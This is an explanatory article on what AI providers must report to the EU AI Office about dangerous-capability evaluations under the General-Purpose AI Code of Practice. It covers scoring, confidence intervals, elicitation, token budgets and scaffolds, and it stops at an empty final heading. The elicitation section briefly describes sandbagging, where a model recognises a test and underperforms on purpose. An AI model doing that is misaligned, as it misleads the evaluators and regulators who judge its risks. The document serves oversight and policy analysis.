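# What providers must report to the EU AI Office about model evaluations under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

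## What is a Safety and Security Model Report, and why does it contain evaluation results?

A Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report) is a document in which an AI company describes what large-scale harm one of its most capable models could cause, how the company tested for that harm, what it did to reduce it, and why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. The company sends the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many kinds of task. A provider is a company that puts such a model on the EU market.

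The AI Act states providers' duties in a few lines and does not mention Model Reports. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (the Code), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, expands those lines into ten detailed commitments. The seventh is to write a Model Report and give it to the AI Office.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at the time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The Commission can also decide to classify a model this way.

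Article 55 also requires providers of these models to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. Under Article 55(1)(a), providers must evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*). They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

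Article 53(1)(a) separately obliges providers to keep technical documentation, and Annex XI lists its contents. For models with systemic risk, Section 2 of the annex, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, calls for a "detailed description of the evaluation strategies, including evaluation results". The strategies have to cover the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations, so a table of scores alone would not be enough. Providers only have to hand over this documentation when the AI Office or a national authority requests it. The obligation to send evaluation results without being asked comes from the Code, not from Article 55(1)(a) or Annex XI.

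### The Code and its signatories

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared it in a process involving many stakeholders, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

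Signing is voluntary, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. The benefit is mainly a simpler relationship with the regulator. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that, for providers that adhere to the Code, enforcement will focus on whether they keep to it. A provider outside the Code still has to satisfy Article 55. It must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

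However, the Code's statement of objectives, by Samwald and colleagues, includes the caveat that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Commission could still find a provider in breach of Article 55 even if the provider delivered every item on the Code's list.

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories do not necessarily have to produce a Model Report, because the safety chapter is optional for providers that neither build nor plan to build a model with systemic risk, and several of the 21 are small firms. Meta is the most prominent company missing from the list. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, objected to "legal uncertainties" in the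 Code and to measures that he thinks go far beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers is on the list either.

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It can now demand documents, test models itself and require corrective measures, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). By late November, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

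### The vocabulary of testing

Readers need a few terms to understand most of what a Model Report must contain about evaluations, and an invented example can introduce them. Suppose a provider wants to know whether its new model could break into computer networks. Its engineers set up 40 practice servers, each with a security flaw and a secret file behind it. Each server is one task, in which the model must find the flaw, get in and retrieve the file.

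A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, the engineers connect it to a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to the server, returns the server's responses, keeps notes and prompts the model for its next step until it succeeds or runs out of time. The complete record of one attempt, including every command, response and line of reasoning, is called a trajectory. The score is the share of tasks on which the model retrieved the file. Suppose the model succeeds on 24 of 40 tasks, or 60 percent, and professional security testers given the same servers succeed on 28, or 70 percent. The testers' score is the human baseline, and on these figures the model looks somewhat weaker than a professional.

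Now suppose that in 8 of its 16 failures the model never tried, because it had been trained to refuse requests of this kind. A refusal under those conditions doesn't show that the model is unable to do the task. If the engineers count refusals as failures, the score stays at 60 percent. If they count them as successes as a precaution, the score rises to 80 percent, which is above the professionals' score, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

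OpenAI faced this choice when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, and it counted refusals as successes. Martino Lena (2026) cites this example from the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model) in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Lena calls it a defensible decision about whether to risk overstating an ability or missing it, but a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot know what it measures. The scaffold raises a similar problem, because the same model may score higher with better tools or more time.

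### How evaluations enter the decision to release

Before a signatory puts a model on the market it must complete what Samwald and colleagues call a full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process. It begins with identifying risks. The provider compiles a list of risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and works out which of them are systemic for this model. Whatever that exercise turns up, it must also include four "specified" systemic risks:

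- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, meaning that the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, meaning that the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning that the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers.

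For each risk, the provider writes one or more scenarios of how the harm might happen. In the invented case, one scenario might be that criminals with modest skills use the model to shut down a hospital's network.

The next step is analysis, in which the provider runs the formal evaluations. The provider gathers background information that does not depend on the model, such as past incidents and the abilities of rival products, and tests the model. It then uses both to trace how the harm could unfold and to estimate its probability and severity. The 40 servers would be one test among several. Examples in the Code include question-and-answer sets, red-teaming (the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires) and human uplift studies, in which researchers measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to catch behaviour nobody thought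 to look for. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods for both the tests and the estimate, but the estimate can be as coarse as the word "moderate".

The provider then decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must have defined systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A tier for cyber offence might begin where a model breaks into 75 percent of the practice servers unaided. A score of 60 percent puts the model below that threshold and 80 percent puts it above, so the decision about refusals determines which safeguards the provider needs before release. Providers must add a safety margin for such errors, including the possibility that the tests underestimated what the model can do.

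If the provider finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards or restrict the release, then repeat the identification, analysis and decision steps before proceeding. It must also use evaluations to test whether the safeguards it relies on withstand people who try to get around them. Throughout development, the provider also runs lighter, often automated checks at trigger points it sets in advance. These checks need not meet the Code's quality standards for full evaluations.

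Last comes the Model Report. Its contents follow five of the Code's measures:

| Measure | What the Model Report must contain |
|---|---|
| 7.1 | A description of the model and of how the provider intends it to behave |
| 7.2 | The reasons for proceeding, with a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable |
| 7.3 | Documentation of how the provider identified, analysed and mitigated the risks, including all relevant evaluation results |
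| 7.4 | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers |
| 7.5 | Any material changes that the model brings to the wider landscape of systemic risk |

The report includes evaluation results under Measure 7.3 because they help show which risk tier a model has reached, and the tier informs the decision to release it. If the AI Office received only the conclusion that cyber risk is acceptable because the model is below the 75 percent line, its staff could not tell whether the model lacked the capability or had refused the tasks, or whether the scaffold was adequate. One of the Code's stated objectives is to enable the AI Office to assess whether providers comply, and to assess compliance with a duty to evaluate, the Office needs to see some of the details of the evaluations. The Code ties the level of detail to the level of risk and lets small firms report less.

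### When the report arrives and who can read it

Under Measure 7.7, a signatory must normally give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. This is a notification rather than an application for approval, because the measure does not require the signatory to wait for an answer.

The signatory may also deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory sends an interim report without delay. The interim report needs to contain only the information in Measures 7.2 and 7.5, not Measure 7.3, so the scores, test descriptions and sample outputs can all reach the AI Office after the public has begun to use the model. Until the full report arrives, staff may have a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable without most of the evidence for it. A careful provider would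 presumably cite its main results in the argument anyway, but the Code does not require this.

The delay applies only to delivering the report. The provider must still finish the full assessment before release, and Commitment 7 requires it to have created the report by then as well. A company that used the 15 days to run its tests would breach the Code.

A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the report's justification, such as a serious incident or a marked improvement in testing methods. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

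Providers must give the AI Office the report without redactions, except those required by national security laws that apply to them. This exception could matter most for tests of nuclear or biological knowledge, where governments classify some of the material. Providers cannot withhold trade secrets, but Article 78 of the Act, on confidentiality, protects them once the AI Office has them.

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish only a summarised version of the report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the summary must include high-level descriptions of the assessment's results and of the safeguards. No summary is required for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than one that the provider has already assessed or that was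 on the market before the Code was published. Providers may publish more, and the Code allows them to deliver the full report through a public link. If they don't publish the full report, outside researchers have to rely on any published summary and the provider's system card, and it is up to the AI Office to check the evaluations in the full report.

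## What must the report say about how evaluations were designed, run and scored?

Most of what a provider has to report about its tests comes from one sentence of the Code, Measure 7.3(1)(e). The Model Report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", together with descriptions of:

- (i) how the provider conducted the evaluations;
- (ii) the tests and tasks;
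- (iii) how it scored them;
- (iv) how it elicited the model, meaning the technical work of bringing out everything the model can do;
- (v) how the scores compare with human baselines "(where applicable)", across versions of the model and across evaluation settings.

Clause (iv) refers to a separate set of requirements, which the next section covers. The other four clauses only name topics. They don't mention sample sizes, numbers of runs, error bars or checks on graders, so two providers could run the same test and send the AI Office very different amounts of information about it.

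### What each clause covers

A provider must report all relevant results, not only the reassuring ones. If it tests a model's hacking skills with two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks scored in a fixed way) and the model does alarmingly well on one of them, it must report both results. But the provider makes the first judgement about which results are relevant and doesn't have to list the tests it left out, so AI Office staff can't tell from the report how selective it was.

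The provider also chooses how to summarise a result, and can report the mean score without the maximum. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) expect these two figures to be the most informative in most cases. The mean reflects the model's typical behaviour. The maximum usually reflects its most worrying output, which matters because one dangerous answer about a pathogen could be enough to do harm.

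Under clause (i), staff should learn whether the model answered written questions or worked on a live server, and under what conditions. The provider can more easily leave out how many times it ran each test or which text-generation settings it used. Developers often omit such details when they publish results. According to EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a collection of reported benchmark results, 78 percent of results are missing at least one detail of the setup, most often the output length or the text-generation settings.

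Clause (ii), on the tests and tasks, leaves room for very brief descriptions. Anthropic's public report on Claude Opus 4 included results from a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that readers couldn't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning, or how detailed the answers had to be. Anthropic published that report before the Code existed and for a different audience, so it doesn't show what the company now sends the AI Office. But a provider that used the same wording in a Model Report could argue that it had described the test.

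An accurate description of an evaluation can still mislead. OpenAI disclosed that it had tested o3 on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in laboratory protocols, that required only one correct answer per question. o3 scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1, which suggested that it was no better at virology. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on the harder version it recommends, which requires identifying every correct answer. o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier version may have reached a ceiling.

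SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI can't be faulted for missing it. But clause (ii) wouldn't clearly require a provider to warn the AI Office that a test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between models.

The clause doesn't mention the number of tasks either, or how the provider chose them if it used only part of a test. It also omits leakage, where test questions end up in the training data and the model may simply remember the answers. Leakage tends to exaggerate the risk on a test of dangerous abilities, but it could make the model look safer than it is on a test of whether it behaves well. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that evaluators keep part of each test private and compare the model's scores on the public and private parts.

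Clause (iii) is easy to satisfy when a test has a clear pass or fail result, such as whether the model retrieved a secret file. Open-ended answers need a grader, which is often another AI model, and AI graders make mistakes. ISED warns that an AI grader counting refusals may systematically misclassify answers and skew the score. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI graders favour models from their own family. They also note that an overly strict marking scheme, such as one that rejects a correct answer in different units, can hide a real ability. A provider that writes "an AI model graded the answers against a marking scheme" has described the scoring, but staff still don't know whether the grader was right 99 percent of the time or 80 percent.

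Clause (v), on comparisons, is the most specific of the four. In its public report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model's chemical and biological results only with those of other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison was uneven because the experts took a harder version of the test than the model did.

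The words "where applicable" allow a provider to leave out a human baseline, and the clause doesn't require it to explain why. The provider may have good reasons, such as cost, legal limits on who may see the questions, or models already being far ahead of people. If the provider does include a baseline, the clause doesn't require it to describe the people who were tested. A score from three students with an hour each is much easier for a model to beat than one from fifteen professionals with a day each.

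The comparisons across versions and settings have no such exception. If a provider tested the model with both a short and a long time limit, it should report how the scores differed. Differences between versions can also be the opposite of what one would expect. McCaslin and colleagues mention two tests of dangerous tasks on which an OpenAI model scored higher with its safeguards in place than without them, possibly because the training that removed its refusals had also made it less capable.

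### Internal and external validity

The Code has stricter rules for running evaluations than for describing them. Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which consists of internal validity, external validity and reproducibility (whether others can obtain consistent results).

Internal validity means that results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" and free from flaws in method that could undermine them. If a practice server crashes halfway through a task and the provider counts this as the model's failure, the test has lost some internal validity. The Code's Glossary lists ways to demonstrate it, including:

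- using large enough samples and measuring statistical significance and power (the chance of detecting a real effect);
- keeping test data out of training, for instance by respecting canary strings, which are unique markers that developers can search for and filter out;
- re-running evaluations under different conditions;
- inspecting trajectories in detail;
- reducing bias among human graders, for instance by hiding whose answers they are marking or by reporting how often they agree.

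External validity means that the results are a suitable proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. For example, a practice server with nobody defending it may be easier to break into than a hospital network with a security team. To demonstrate external validity, a provider may document the test environment, its variety and how it differs from the real world. External validity is hard to demonstrate well. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists benchmarks that companies could use for the Code's four specified risks, but cautions that benchmark scores don't clearly map to the capacity for real-world harm.

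None of these methods is compulsory. The Glossary introduces both lists with "may be shown by, e.g.", so a provider can demonstrate validity in other ways. More importantly for the AI Office, Measure 7.3 doesn't require the provider to include the demonstration in the Model Report. A provider that calculated error bars, checked its graders and searched the training data for leaked questions could therefore submit a report that looked much the same as one from a provider that had done none of this.

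AI Office staff can get more information in two ways. They could argue that error bars fall under the opening of Measure 7.3(1), which covers "any information relevant to understanding" the results of the risk analysis. Measure 10.1 also requires providers to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and hand it over on request, but staff must first realise that something is missing and ask for it.

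Company policies won't necessarily settle what the Code leaves open. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for the risk-management policy that the Code requires of each signatory. Its summary commits the company to "scientific standards for internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility" and to "comprehensive model reports". A company that copied those lines would restate its duties under the Code without deciding whether its reports should include error bars.

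A precise risk tier can require more detailed reporting. In one of the template's examples, a model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve, "with 50% reliability", challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. To show that its model is below that tier, a provider would need to report repeated runs and how long the tasks take people.

### One test, reported twice

Suppose a provider has set a cyber risk tier that begins where a model solves 40 percent of a certain kind of hacking task. It tests a new model on 40 such tasks and could write up the result in either of two ways. The thin version reads:

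> The model attempted 40 cybersecurity tasks. In each, it had to break into a practice server and explain how it did so. An AI grader marked each task as solved or unsolved. The model solved 12 tasks.

The full version reads:

> The model attempted each of 40 cybersecurity tasks five times. Each task required it to break into a practice server and explain how it did so. An AI grader marked every attempt, and a task counted as solved if at least three of the five attempts succeeded. The model solved 12 tasks, or 30 percent (95% confidence interval: 18 to 45 percent, Wilson method). It succeeded at least once on 17 tasks. Two engineers re-marked 50 of the 200 attempts without seeing the grader's marks. They disagreed with the grader once, on an attempt it had wrongly marked as a failure. Six professional security testers, with eight hours per task, solved 18 tasks on average.

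The provider could argue that either version satisfies clauses (i) to (iii), because both describe what the model did, what the tasks were and who marked them. The thin version is weaker on clause (v) because it has no comparisons, but the provider could say that it had no human baseline and had tested only one version of the model in one setting.

A reader of the thin version sees a score of 30 percent, ten points below the threshold, and may conclude that the model is safely under it. The confidence interval in the full version shows that this would be premature. The 40 tasks are a sample of the many similar tasks that the provider could have used, and the model might have done better or worse on a different sample. The Wilson method gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the observed score reasonably well. For a score of 30 percent on 40 tasks, the range contains every rate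 *p* for which

|0.30 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 40)

This holds for rates from about 18 to 45 percent. The threshold, *p* = 0.40, lies inside that range because the left side is 0.10 and the right side is about 0.15. A model that could solve 40 percent of such tasks in the long run would still solve 12 or fewer out of 40 about one time in eight.

With 40 tasks, the model would have to solve nine or fewer for the whole interval to fall below the threshold. Solving 30 of 100 tasks would give the same score but a narrower interval, from about 22 percent to just under 40 percent. Repeating the same 40 tasks doesn't narrow the interval in this way, because it shows how consistent the model is on those tasks but adds no new ones.

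A statistically trained reader could calculate the interval from the thin version because it gives both numbers, but couldn't if the provider had written only "30 percent". Even with both numbers, the reader wouldn't know what "solved" meant. In the full version, the model succeeded at least once on 17 of the 40 tasks, or 42.5 percent, which is over the threshold. Whether that is the right figure depends on how the provider defined the tier, but a criminal who can try five times may care more about whether the model succeeds once than whether it succeeds three times.

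The other details affect how much a reader can rely on the score. The engineers' check suggests that the grader is mostly accurate, although its one known mistake made the model look less capable than it is. The professionals' average of 45 percent shows that the threshold is close to expert performance, so placing the model on the wrong side of it could have serious consequences.

### How the Code's list compares with STREAM

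STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports") is more prescriptive about reporting than the Code. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025, a month after the Code, and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups, and most set out a minimum for partial credit and further details for full credit. For example, a report earns partial credit on uncertainty if it gives an error measure such as a confidence interval, and full credit if it also gives the number of runs.

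STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a provider could meet every criterion while describing a bad test. The table sorts the 28 criteria by whether the Code's reporting measures name each one, arguably cover it through a broader term, or leave it out. Some placements are debatable.

| STREAM group | Demanded by the Code | Implied | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Example question and answer | Capability and threat that the test addresses; scores that would rule a capability in or out | None |
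| Test construction, grading and scoring | Type of question and scoring method | Number of questions; how human graders worked; which AI model graded; how the AI grader worked | How the provider created and checked the marking scheme; who the human graders were; how often they agreed; whether anyone checked the AI grader |
| Elicitation | Model version; elicitation techniques | Safeguards active during the test | None |
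| Performance | Summary scores; results under other test conditions | None | Uncertainty and number of runs |
| Baselines | Human scores, where applicable | Another point of comparison if there is no human baseline | Who the human participants were; their working conditions; why there is no human baseline |
| Interpretation | Conclusions and the evidence for them; predictions about near-term performance | Evidence that would have changed the conclusions; time available to interpret the results | Notable disagreements about the results |

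On this reading, the Code requires nine of the criteria, implies ten and omits nine. Most of the omitted criteria would help a reader decide how far to trust a score, by showing whether the graders were reliable, how much the score might vary, and whether the human baseline was fair. The Glossary lists several of them as optional ways to show internal validity.

The Code requires more than STREAM in some respects. It requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, while STREAM requires one example. It also covers every systemic risk and every type of evaluation, whereas the first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. Neither ensures that providers report information about leakage, because STREAM has no separate criterion for it and the Code mentions it only among the examples in its Glossary.

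STREAM and the Code also differ on where the information has to be. Under STREAM, only information in the report itself counts, so human scores that a benchmark's creators have published elsewhere don't count unless the report includes them. The Code lets providers refer to reports they have already sent to the AI Office. This saves providers work, but AI Office staff may have to piece together the account of a single test from several documents.

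Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess the public reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of the 23 criteria in their summary, and no report met the other seven. Individual tests met fewer criteria. OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of the 20 that applied, Anthropic's met 11 of 23 and Google's met 5 of 19. The sample is small and the scoring involved judgement, although the researchers invited each company to challenge their assessments.

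All three companies had used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google reported confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human baselines but no confidence intervals. If these omissions appeared in a Model Report, the AI Office could cite clause (v) to ask Google for the baseline, but it would have no equally clear clause for requesting confidence intervals from OpenAI and Anthropic.

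There is a reasonable case for leaving the Code's list general, but it is weaker for basic statistics. Providers use many kinds of evaluation, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that some of their criteria may need adapting for red-teaming or human uplift studies. ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming or limit innovation. However, ISED also proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals, and when McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers, they found that many of their criteria take only a few sentences to meet.

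To decide what to ask when a provider sends something like the thin entry, AI Office staff could also use guidance that the EU helped to develop. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, an international network of government evaluators that includes the EU has completed its first best-practice document. It covers what logs to keep and how to keep evaluations comparable, including their settings and scoring criteria. It builds on draft practices for automated benchmarks from NIST, the US standards agency. The guidance is for third-party evaluators and doesn't add to the Code's requirements.

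## What must the report say about how the model's abilities were drawn out?

In the invented hacking test, the model failed 16 of the 40 tasks, and in eight of those it refused to try. The other eight failures are also ambiguous, because the score would be the same whatever caused them. The model may have been unable to break into those servers. It may also have had unclear instructions or poor tools, or run out of computing time while it was still making progress. Or it may have recognised the test and done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

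A low score is reassuring if the model can't do the tasks. If it can, someone with better software, more money or a way around the model's refusals could get more out of it than the provider did. Researchers call this failure to draw out a model's full abilities under-elicitation. Skimping on elicitation saves a provider money and tends to make its model look safer, so the AI Office has good reason to ask how much the provider did.

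### The standard for elicitation

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art, which the Glossary defines as going beyond best practice. The techniques must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives during the test, such as by sandbagging. The appendix suggests adapting the computing time, rate limits, scaffold and tools, writing better prompts, and fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular purpose).

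The appendix also requires the provider to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario. If the scenario is that criminals shut down a hospital's network, the provider's engineers must get at least as much out of the model as those criminals could. The provider must also at least match the context in which it expects people to use the model, including the scaffolds and tools of products it is planning or considering, and of known products built on similar models unless it can rule out a similar use. If similar models already run inside coding agents with internet access, testing in a chat window without those tools would usually not be enough.

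How much effort it takes to match the misusers depends on which misusers the provider assumes. The Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe one type of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, but Appendix 3.2 has no such figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates companies' risk policies, found a similar gap in one company's policy. The company tied its elicitation effort to attackers' resources and listed its techniques, but it didn't say what resources it assumed or how much computing power it would use for fine-tuning.

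### What the provider has to report

Under Measure 7.3(1)(e)(iv), the Model Report must describe "how the model was elicited (pursuant to Appendix 3.2)". This requirement is much shorter than the appendix and doesn't list any details the description must contain.

In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI introduces its tests of dangerous capabilities by stating that it tried various elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", and that the results are a lower bound on what the model can do. It then gives more detail about many of the individual tests. But a provider that sent the AI Office only the introductory sentence could argue that it had described its elicitation. The Office's staff could reply that a description "pursuant to" Appendix 3.2 has to address the appendix's aims and minimums, including which misusers the provider tried to match.

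Measure 7.3(1)(d)(ii) also requires the provider to compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks "with the model fully elicited". This should show how heavily the provider relies on its safeguards. If the fully elicited model could shut down a hospital's network and the released version couldn't, the case for release depends on the safeguards, which the provider must test separately. However, the provider has to compare risks, not scores, so it could report only "high" for the fully elicited model and "moderate" for the released one. The Code also doesn't define "fully elicited", so a provider that made little effort might base the comparison on a model that other people could get to do much more.

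A reader needs at least the seven details below to judge the elicitation. The last column shows what a provider might write about the invented hacking test. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and testers count them to measure how much work a model does.

| Detail | Why the reader needs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Safeguards or later training may change the score | Release version, plus a helpful-only version trained with few or no refusals |
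| Tools and scaffold | Real users may have better ones | Command line, web search, and automatic summaries of earlier steps |
| Budget per attempt | The model may have run out of time | 50 million tokens, a limit it reached in 3 of its 16 failures |
| Attempts allowed | More attempts give more chances to succeed | Five per task, with one success enough |
| Fine-tuning | Extra training may bring out hidden ability | None |
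| Treatment of refusals | The same answers can produce different scores | Counted as failures, with the 8 refusals listed separately |
| Evidence that more effort wouldn't help | The score may be well below what the model can do | Scores at 10, 25 and 50 million tokens |

Appendix 3.2 mentions techniques that correspond to most of these, but only as examples of what providers can do. Staff may find some of the information elsewhere in the Model Report, because the provider must also describe the resources it gave its testing team, including computing budgets. But they couldn't work out from an overall budget when the provider cut off each attempt.

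### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose a model breaks into a particular server in 10 percent of independent attempts. The probability that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. The probability that it succeeds at least once is therefore

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

A provider could accurately report the same result as a 10 percent success rate per attempt or a 65 percent chance of success within ten attempts. Without the number of attempts, a reader can't tell which kind of figure the provider has reported.

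Averages make this harder. A success rate of 10 percent across 40 servers could mean that the model has a 10 percent chance on every server, in which case it would break into about 26 of them given ten attempts at each. It could also mean that the model always breaks into four servers and never into the other 36, so more attempts wouldn't raise the total. Staff would need the results for each task to tell these cases apart.

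The more relevant figure depends on the scenario. A hacker can usually try again easily, but someone who follows a model's laboratory instructions may lose weeks on each failure, so the success rate of a single attempt may be a better guide in that case.

### How far budgets and scaffolds move scores

The effect of extra effort varies widely between tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five public benchmarks with up to 100 tasks each. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Each model attempted every task ten times, and in half of those attempts it received feedback on whether its answers were correct.

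The table shows two of their results, averaged across the models. The middle column gives the gain from raising the token limit above what published tests typically allow. The last column gives the effect of dividing a fixed total budget among ten attempts and counting the best one, instead of spending it all on a single attempt.

| Benchmark | Gain from a larger budget (percentage points) | One long attempt → ten shorter ones (percent) |
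|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11.9 | 41.7 → 60.6 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 11.7 | 62.5 → 65.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 1.3 | 65.7 → 72.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 | 67.3 → 70.1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 0.3 | 50.1 → 78.4 |

On HealthBench, a provider that tried only longer attempts would have concluded that the models had reached their limit, even though ten shorter attempts raised the score by 28 points. The averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 tasks.

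The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because published tests already use high token limits, up to about 7 million for TerminalBench and 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a larger improvement on software tasks, about 25 percent, when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

Even 10 million tokens can be too few for hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that about 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt with the higher limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average price, a criminal group with €10,000 could afford roughly a thousand attempts, so a provider that capped attempts at 10 million tokens would struggle to show that it had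 matched the resources of misusers.

AISI also measured this effect as a time horizon, the length of task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the leading models' estimated time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. If a provider's cyber risk tier began at 8 hours, its choice of token limit could decide whether a model reached the tier.

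More tokens don't always help, even for hacking. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes joint tests of AI agents in which one model reached its token limit in about 81 percent of its failures on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, yet a much larger budget brought almost no improvement. A provider therefore has to show how the score changed as the budget grew, because how often the model used up its budget doesn't settle whether that budget was adequate.

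McFadyen and colleagues use a simple measure of whether a score is still rising at the limit:

*g* = (score at the full budget − score at half the budget) / log₁₀(2)

This estimates how many percentage points the score would gain from a tenfold increase in the budget if it kept rising at the same rate. The researchers treat anything below one point as weak growth. Suppose the model in the invented test had solved 23 of the 40 tasks at half the budget and 24 at the full budget. Its score would have risen from 57.5 to 60 percent, which makes *g* about 8.3. A single extra solved task produces that figure, so the provider would need more tasks or repeated attempts to show convincingly that the score had levelled off. By this measure, all ten models that AISI tested on its own set of 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

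Scaffolds can affect scores even more than budgets do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games with the standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward the notes it selects. The same model scored 99.9 percent, at lower cost, with a scaffold that also preserved its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same two features had tripled the company's scores a few weeks earlier.

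Many readers nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the predecessor's score came from the standard scaffold. The Code requires providers to compare scores across model versions, and a Model Report that omits details of the scaffolds could mislead AI Office staff in the same way.

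A more specialised scaffold isn't necessarily better, though. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did no better with Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding products than with METR's default scaffolds. A provider that uses a simple scaffold may therefore have drawn out its model's abilities well, but it should be able to show that it tried alternatives.

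### What companies have disclosed

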